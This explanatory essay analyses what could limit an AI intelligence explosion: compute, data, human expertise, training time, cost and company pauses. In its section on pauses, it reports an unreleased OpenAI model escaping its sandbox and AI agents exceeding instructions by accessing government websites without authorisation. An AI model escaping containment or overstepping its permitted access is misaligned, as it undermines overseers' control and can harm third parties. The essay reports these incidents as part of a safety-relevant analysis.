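| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.42 |

The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% range for σ is above about 1.3 in the first version and below about 0.7 in the second. Random error therefore can't explain the disagreement, which comes from the choice of what to count as an input.

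As the price of a unit of computing fell and wages rose, companies bought far more computing per employee, so computing appears to replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential to research.

Whitfill and Wu think the baseline has better data. But they also note that adding the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. This is weaker evidence against the baseline than it looks, because they set research computing at a third of training computing, which puts the size of training runs on both sides of the equation in the second version. That leaves little for prices to explain and pushes σ toward zero. It also means that the number of near-frontier experiments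 never changes in their data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Neither number is reliable enough to settle whether computing power is the limit. The paper is more useful for identifying that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the evidence on computing power mixed. The companies have better data. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its computing power, and if several developers did so for a few years, researchers could replace the assumed third with real figures.

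### The case for small experiments

Better algorithms reduce the computing power an experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that this has happened in the past, and argue that it could let progress keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow in the same proportion, so neither limits the other, and the growth exponent stays at 1.2 in the example above, whatever σ is.

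Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out by assuming that developers use every saving to make their largest models more capable. Those models therefore use as much computing as before, and so does a test at that scale. Eth and Davidson's argument works only if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, or from runs that are ever smaller fractions of the largest ones.

Researchers already learn a lot from small runs by extrapolating. They train a series of models of increasing size, draw a curve through the results and extend it to the size they care about. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolating from very small scales is already possible and that further research could plausibly improve it. Such improvements would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If x rose as fast as the AI workforce, the number of useful experiments would keep up with the number of researchers,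 even without any additional chips.

### The case for large ones

Some improvements help small models only a little but large models a lot. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model is active for each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

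If that advantage grew steadily with size, the design would be less efficient than the older one in the smallest runs. At 10¹⁹ operations, the scale of Patel and Han's largest experiments, it would be only about 0.85 times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only at that size would reject one of the best ideas available. Adding tests at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations would give relative efficiencies of 0.66, 0.85 and 1.1, from the smallest run to the largest, and show that the advantage was growing. All three tests together would use very little computing power compared with a full-size run. But this works only when the trend is smooth and the measurements are precise, and real gains may be less orderly.

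Evidence suggests that such improvements have been very important. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments and published results on individual innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage increases with the size of the training run.

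Patel and Han's results also fit this pattern. At their small scale, six years of better recipes made training only 3.7 times as efficient. Better data added a further twelvefold gain, and together the two amount to about 1.9-fold a year. Chan and colleagues use an estimate of more than sixfold a year for current progress. Scale may explain part of the difference, but Patel and Han tested only published methods and the first stage of training, so they would have missed gains from companies' secret methods or from later stages.

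Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses what this would mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. The automated researchers could have millions of ideas but be unable to tell which would work at full size.

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make a software-driven explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small because of how companies measure their progress. Suppose a company adopts mixture of experts when its training runs use 10²⁰ operations, but doesn't compare its old and new methods until its runs use 10²⁵. It will attribute a fourfold gain to the new design, although most of that gain came from having more chips. If the company instead compares its methods with those from a few months earlier, both versions will soon include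 mixture of experts, and the design's growing advantage will no longer count as new progress. Davidson guesses that companies do measure every few months, so their measured progress is close to what they would have achieved on a fixed number of chips.

If that guess is right, there is one less reason to think that estimates of past progress are too high. It would still be unclear whether researchers could have found the same improvements without ever-larger experiments.

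### Anthropic's training runs

Some of the missing evidence came out in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

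IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made similar points. He added that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is no longer very large compared with the supply of chips. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed, which is typical for training, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would finish the run in about a month. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, a data center of that size, as the world's largest in September 2024, and finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since. On that trend, the largest site would have passed a million H100 equivalents by late summer 2026, enough to finish the run in three days. The world's entire stock of chips in January 2026 could have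 finished it in about five hours.

This weakens the case for a tight bottleneck. If training runs stay below 10²⁶ operations while a company's chips multiply, the number of full-size experiments the company can run rises every year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that this number was constant.

Kaplan's figure covers most models, though, and may leave out the most important ones. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes both the first stage of training and later training by trial and error. Another participant replies that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models had used more.

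Kaplan's two statements are compatible, because developers use chips to find better algorithms as well as to train models. A company could keep its training runs the same size, put all its new chips into experiments and make rapid progress through better algorithms. That progress might slow sharply if the supply of chips stopped growing, even though it would appear not to depend on hardware. So we can't infer how fast algorithms would improve with a fixed supply of chips from their having driven most recent gains.

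It suggests that a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop AI progress soon. Whether a shortage would prevent a runaway is less certain. Small experiments seem informative enough to rule out a σ near zero, at which extra researchers would be useless without extra chips. But there is little reason to trust the estimate of 2.58 either. If σ is somewhat below 1, automation could speed up research considerably before the shortage took effect, and the growth of the chip supply would then limit progress.

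### How far software could go on the same chips

Even if experiments don't hold research back, software must at some point stop improving. Five of the 12 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate are the gap in learning efficiency between the first human-level AI and a person. Forethought assumes that training such an AI will take 10²⁹ operations, whereas a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ while growing up and learning, at 10¹⁵ a second for thirty years.

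The gap may be smaller by Kaplan's figures. If developers can build expert-level AI with 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁹, they will already have gained two of those five orders of magnitude when the loop starts. Only a thousandfold gain would remain before software caught up with human learning.

The next table shows why this matters. It uses the loop with p = 1.2 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and assumes that efficiency grows freely until it reaches the ceiling.

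| Improvement possible on the same chips | Highest pace, relative to the start | Months until efficiency reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 4 times | 26 |
| 100,000-fold | 10 times | 31 |
| 1 billion-fold | 63 times | 34 |
| 1 trillion-fold | 250 times | 35 |

A higher ceiling makes the runaway much larger but hardly delays its end, just as a larger stock of gas would for a planet. The last row is probably unrealistic, because Forethought estimates that progress could be at most about 100 times as fast as it has been recently, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. The fourfold increase in pace over two years in the first row would change the world greatly, but it would be a modest runaway.

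The later rows depend on AI becoming much more efficient than the brain. Davidson and Tom Houlden have estimated how much more, partly from Chinchilla scaling, the finding that developers get the most out of a given amount of computing by increasing a language model's size and its training data together. By this standard, people have brains that are far too large for the little data they learn from, and the ideal learner would have a brain the size of a honeybee's and study for a million years.

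Tillman's doubt about this estimate is understandable. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so the imaginary learner would do less than half as much computing as a person does in thirty years. The arithmetic is plausible, but the rule comes from experiments on language models trained on text. No one knows whether the rule applies to brains, or whether something so small could learn everything a person can, however long it studied.

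Forethought also considers a much smaller explosion plausible. In one of its scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. The larger estimates also shift the limit from computing to learning material, because a learner that saves on computing by studying for a million years needs a million years' worth of material.

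## Whether data or skilled people are the limit

If better software keeps increasing what each chip can do, training data could run short before computing power does. The supply of human-written text on the internet is nearly fixed, and developers may need all of it within a few years. They are replacing it mostly with data generated by AI systems, although people still have to set many of the problems and judge the results.

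### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that language models would be using all the world's high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028. Experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages trained models better than hand-picked books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Researchers had also found that a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five.

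The revised method starts from Google's index, which holds about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but training on it more than once makes up for much of the loss. The effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

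The largest known training sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The stock grows by at most 10% a year. The full projection, which also considers how much computing power developers will be able to afford, gives an 80% range of 2026 to 2032 for when training sets will match the stock.

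Demand for text grows exponentially, so doubling the stock would delay the date it runs out by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social media would gain about a year and a half, though it would seriously harm privacy. They calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

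Chan and colleagues infer from the projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. That date may be too early if training runs stay small. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, needs only about 18 trillion tokens under the usual rule of 20 tokens for each of a model's adjustable numbers. But developers often train smaller models on much more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the ratio of text to model size at up to 100 times what the rule recommends. At that extreme, the same run would need 180 trillion tokens, more than half the stock.

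Public text therefore behaves like a stock, but training doesn't consume it. Developers "run out" when a single training run already includes all of it. They could then still train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before leveling off.

### Learning from checked attempts

Developers have already found a partial substitute. In mathematics and coding, a model can produce its own training data in four steps:

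1. It receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests.
2. It makes many different attempts.
3. The checker marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to work the way it did in the successful attempts.

This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product can be practically impossible. The model can therefore learn from solutions that no person has written down. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by learning entirely from games against itself.

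The method is riskier without a reliable check. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output, which became more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduced the damage.

When a model's answers can be checked, more chips allow more attempts, so computing power can largely replace training text. Someone still has to supply problems at the right level of difficulty, usually as "environments", simulated workplaces in which a model can act and receive a score. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes one supplier where a single engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one weakness noticed in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, the head of another supplier, Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, who are scarce,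 and he expects that rushing the work would produce "slop".

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue credits much of the past year's visible progress to custom tasks and other data that companies collected for particular skills. Such data has no fixed total. More spending can increase the rate of supply, and AI could increase it much further once it can build good training environments without specialists.

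### When the answer takes months

Chan and colleagues contrast AI research, where agents can quickly test a change and see the result, with fields such as biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. A program's tests may finish in seconds, while a drug might need weeks of testing in cell cultures and years in patients. Transformer's extreme example is an anti-ageing drug whose effect might take 60 years to measure.

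Noise lengthens the delay because the random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of measurements. If the error in one measurement is ten times as large as the effect, it takes about 100 repeats to bring the error in the average down to the size of the effect, and several hundred to be confident that the effect is real. A laboratory with enough money can run repeats side by side, but it can't do the same with experiments that each depend on the last result. Twenty such experiments of a month each take twenty months, however intelligent the experimenter is.

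Self-driving cars show the difference. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that these cars followed a similar development path to AlphaZero, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems limited how fast each version could learn. Real-world data also has a supply rate, but much of that data depends on how long events take, which money can't always shorten.

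### Davidson's case that data would only cause a delay

AI research has fast feedback, so a shortage of biological data would not necessarily stop AI from improving AI. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that no shortage of data would stop this. He expects AI to design a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, or less, before it learns most of the world's jobs.

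He argues that a software-driven explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data, because better software means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better data, and Patel and Han's small experiments support this. Most of the improved text collections they tested were selected from one web archive, and Dwarkesh notes that such selection can only improve data so much. Davidson accepts much of this. He writes that developers have so far improved data by extracting what skilled people already know, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best people, he argues, it will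 have to construct better examples from scratch.

He also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist at first, and AI might work less well with the new design than with the old one. It could write the material itself, but that would take time and computing power.

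Davidson thinks both problems would slow an explosion but not prevent it, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. In the growth equation, this lowers k but leaves the exponent p unchanged. If every step took 50% longer, the loop with p = 1.2 would blow up after about 52 months instead of 35.

The argument therefore depends on the handicap staying constant. In that loop, each doubling of efficiency takes 87% as long as the one before. If the shortage of good data made each doubling a further 15% slower than the last, the two effects would cancel and growth would be only exponential. Davidson gives a plausible reason to expect a constant handicap: AI faces the same lack of human examples at every stage above human level. But nobody has measured whether the handicap is constant. Writing problems hard enough for a much more capable model might well become steadily more difficult,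 even if checking the answers remains easier than finding them.

He concedes that data shortages could significantly delay the point at which AI matches human researchers, because there is plenty of data about coding but little about skills such as choosing a promising research question. After that point, he would be surprised if shortages more than doubled the length of an explosion. In a Forethought podcast in November, he still held that they wouldn't stop one.

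### AI that excels only in the laboratory

Reed objects that improving at AI research won't make AI good at much else. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, and Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its own tests without becoming more able in the world. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automatic graders accept on a popular coding test.

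According to Reed, Davidson's learning algorithm would not solve this even if it needed only a thousandth of the usual data, because for most tasks the necessary data doesn't exist. The internet has a great deal of advice about negotiating or running a company but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Training on such text is like teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. Coding is unusual because the code online is the work itself.

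Simulation might fill the gap, but Reed doubts it. An AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, also doesn't exist until people act. Companies would have to use AI throughout the economy to get that information.

Forethought's partial answer is that developers could look for a learning algorithm that transfers between very different digital tasks, then check it on a few real ones. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both, and the transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. He expects that in competitive industries AI would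 learn to do most work within a year of the explosion, though he admits companies might refuse to share their data.

Reed told Transformer that real-world experience matters even for the research stage. Running huge computing clusters and coordinating many projects rely on knowledge that people have never written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and learning to use the data would take even longer. He therefore expects a takeoff to last several years longer.

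Reed's case is convincing for skills that AI can practise only outside the laboratory. It is weaker for AI research, since an AI company can watch its own systems work on real research and correct their mistakes. A data shortage would therefore most likely lead to uneven progress. AI research would accelerate, while AI's usefulness in medicine or business would grow only as fast as real-world results arrived, so the shortage would limit a runaway's effects more than the runaway itself.

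### A workforce of millions

The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, though exact figures are hard to find. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models working on a set of AI research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. They divide the first number by the second to get 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

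That is thousands of times the present human workforce, but it is an upper limit in one respect, because it is based on the company using all of its capacity for running models on AI researchers, with none left for customers.

A shortage of skilled people can hold back the AI loop only while some of the work still needs them, because the loop produces its own researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI is already strong at writing experiment code. There is less evidence about whether it can rescue a large training run that is going wrong, which relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions. As AI takes over more tasks, people may spend more of their time checking its work.

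### What eight times as much code implies

We can use Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer to estimate how much the remaining human work matters. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa models what the rise implies for "researcher uplift", the factor by which a researcher's total output increases. The modelling is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, planning and writing, and that AI speeds up only the coding. If research output depends on the two halves with an elasticity of substitution σ of 1, then

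uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher less than three times as productive.

The two halves might be stronger complements than this, so that extra code is of little use without extra thought. In the extreme case, σ is 0 and a researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions. AI that wrote code instantly would free half the working week, so the researcher could do twice as much of the other work. The researcher could then use only twice as much code, which rules out an eightfold rise.

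For other values of σ, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming they divide their time as productively as possible.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time still spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

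The uplift hardly changes with σ because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where the effects of σ nearly cancel. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence. The other columns change much more. With σ at 0.3, researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible, so σ is probably at least 0.5. Anthropic could narrow down σ by recording how its researchers use their time, one of the measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend.

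The figure of 2.8 is probably too high for coding alone. AI may help more with routine code than with important code, which would reduce the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. It may also use more lines for the same task. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for both effects gives about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be producing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that any help from AI with the half of the job that isn't coding would raise it.

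The pace of the company's research rises less than this, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, and finds that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### How a small human share holds back the whole

Kwa's formula also works for other divisions of labour. The next table assumes that AI makes part of the work 100 times as fast and leaves the rest at human speed.

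| Share of the original work that stays at human speed | Overall speed-up if σ = 0 | Overall speed-up if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 28 |
| 1% | 50 | 84 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

With fixed proportions, a human share of 1% halves the speed-up. With a share of 10%, people would spend 92% of their time on what used to be a tenth of their job. A company in that position might have millions of AI researchers and still be short of people to decide which results to trust.

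Experts take years to train, so hiring can barely increase the supply of human researchers in the short term. But unlike a planet, which can't reduce its need for gas, AI can reduce the need for people one task at a time. The limit set by skilled people therefore looks temporary, unless people choose to keep some of the work for themselves. It could still constrain an AI company tightly until shortly before it disappeared.

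## Whether time, cost or deliberate restraint is the limit

An AI model can't help build its successor until it has finished training. If training takes some minimum time, that limits how fast the feedback loop can run, however many chips and researchers a company has.

The philosopher Toby Ord studies this limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a Forethought paper from August 2026. He points out that AI improves in rounds, because developers have to build a model and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The growth equation dX/dt = kX^p leaves out this delay and assumes that every gain speeds up further growth immediately.

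His everyday example is the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the howl well enough, but a step in AI can last months.

### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity by some finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

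1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a short journey.
2. Ability eventually passes every level if the rounds continue forever.

The proof has three cases. If the first condition fails, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability. If the second fails, ability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, all the rounds are over by a certain date, and ability has passed every level by then.

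Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an infinite time, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on, add up to two years. Huge gains in each round can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round lasts 1/n of a year and multiplies ability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability has more than 600 digits after four rounds, but it never reaches infinity. In another, the rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to ability. Ability then does reach infinity, although it has grown by only about 14 after a million rounds.

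Whether a model reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. Under the rule dX/dt = X², a quantity goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If the quantity instead increases by its square once per round, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. With three-month rounds, it grows more than three-million-fold in 15 months, even though it never reaches infinity in a finite time.

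### A minimum length for each round

Yudkowsky's series of doublings, which take two years, then one year, then half a year, is a simple example of shrinking rounds. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had described the same series in 1985, for AI that takes over the work of making computers faster and runs on the computers it improves. Ord notes practical obstacles, including the time factories need and the growing amounts of labour and money that better chips have required.

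The table compares Solomonoff's loop with one in which no round can take less than three months.

| Round | Speed after the round | End of round, no minimum (months) | End of round, three-month minimum (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.3 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 63 |
| 20 | 1 million | Just under 48 | 93 |

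The two loops are identical for almost four years. At 48 months, when the first reaches infinity, the second is 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but doing so repeatedly with the same model would probably soon stop helping. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

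If each round also improves AI by about the same factor, which Ord finds plausible, an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at something like its old pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
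4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

A forming planet also has a minimum timescale, the couple of years that sound needs to cross its envelope, but cooling takes so much longer that this minimum hardly matters. AI starts much closer to its limit, because training efficiency doubles about every four and a half months and a large training run takes about three months.

### What training time does to the software loop

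Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the slow steps in AI research, but they know of no direct evidence on how much such steps limit progress. They describe two ways to reduce the delay. Developers can improve a finished model with further training instead of starting again. They can also make training more efficient, so that it takes less time to reach a given level of ability. After two doublings of efficiency, a three-month run would take about three weeks on the same chips. This helps less if developers use the efficiency gains to make the next model better, as they usually have.

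Suppose we add a training delay to the earlier software loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which has a growth exponent of 1.2. In this version, a new model is ready every three months, and the previous one does all the research until then.

| Gain in efficiency | Months if every gain helps at once | Months with three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 17 | 20 |
| 1,000 times | 26 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 33 | 43 |
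| 1 trillion times | 35 | 51 |

The delay removes the blow-up at 35 months, but growth doesn't settle into an exponential, because each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord's third phase would require something else to hold those gains steady. Training time therefore seems too weak to prevent a very large acceleration on its own. It adds only about three months to the first 32-fold gain, which is less than the uncertainty in almost every other number in the calculation.

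### What measurements can't settle

Ord warns that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth law. An explosion depends on how growth behaves at every level, including those AI hasn't reached. Returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. He would still count returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as limited evidence against one.

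Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points. Ability then grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It increases more than a thousandfold in the first year but remains finite at every later date, so a rising growth rate does not by itself imply a date when ability becomes infinite.

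For the same reason, a second doubling of Anthropic's pace would be good evidence that the acceleration was continuing, but it wouldn't show how far it would go. Ord suggests also watching how the returns change, and how fast and how far generation times fall. He thinks governments might require the leading companies to report those times, especially for pretraining and for later training by trial and error.

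The pace of AI progress may matter more for safety than the exact shape of the curve. If AI research ran ten times as fast, even without further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's progress, a pace Ord considers dangerous.

### Whether AI growth thins its own supply

A planet that opens a gap pushes away gas it would otherwise take in. AI companies may similarly limit their own supply if their growth makes computing scarce and expensive. Anthropic's accounts are a partial test of this.

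Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), from 48% in the previous quarter (Makhana Mornings, 2026, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*). These figures imply that spending on computing rose by about 77% in three months, while revenue rose by 47%.

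Part of the increase came from $5 billion of short-term computing, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts. If demand grows before a company's cheaper computing is available, the company must pay the higher price or turn customers away. In this sense, fast growth makes additional computing more expensive.

The operating loss is weaker evidence. According to Makhana Mornings, Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but the quarter included a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing costs were clearly rising, but they had not yet made growth unaffordable.

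OpenAI has had to ration computing more openly. In September it temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200-a-month plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining capacity, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Serving a popular model can take chips away from the research that would improve it. But its customers also pay for new chips, so the model's popularity could either slow research or speed it up.

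Electricity could tighten the shortage. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, and their total computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in two years and, if chips became no more efficient, would need over 100 gigawatts, about twenty times what New York City uses. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the real figure should be lower, but developers would still need many new power supplies quickly.

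These shortages look more like a limit on the rate of delivery than like the gap a planet opens in its disk. High prices encourage suppliers to build more factories and power plants, whereas a gap doesn't bring more gas into the disk. The premium on short-term computing should also shrink when contracted capacity arrives, unless demand has grown again by then. If demand keeps exceeding supply, computing could stay expensive and slow the loop for years, but we can't tell from one quarter's accounts whether that will happen.

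Growth may also produce opposition, which slows AI only if it changes what companies do or what the law allows. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff no longer think it safe to release their companies' strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new models altogether. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions are also growing in Washington.

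### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September the company again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

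OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour, so a gain in capability contributed directly to the delay. But the September training pause was short and ended on 1 October.

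Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a model, so anyone who stole them could run it. The delay did not follow an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about the delay.

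Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

The two assessments are compatible because Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the forecasters ask when dangerous AI will arrive. Research on algorithms continues during the six-week delay, so the training run can start with better methods than it would have had in November. If every company stopped all research for those six weeks, the whole growth curve would shift six weeks later.

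According to one comment on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This reduces research labour in the growth equation, so its effect could outlast the delay if those researchers don't return, but it would shrink as AI took over more of the research.

### A waiting period before AI builds its successor

Amodei also proposes a law that would lengthen the feedback loop. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.

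In Ord's terms, this would set a legal minimum generation time. In the three-month loop above, a further 90-day wait means the model before last does the research. A thousandfold gain then takes about 40 months instead of 32, and a millionfold gain takes 57 instead of 43. The delay grows because each late start also holds up later models.

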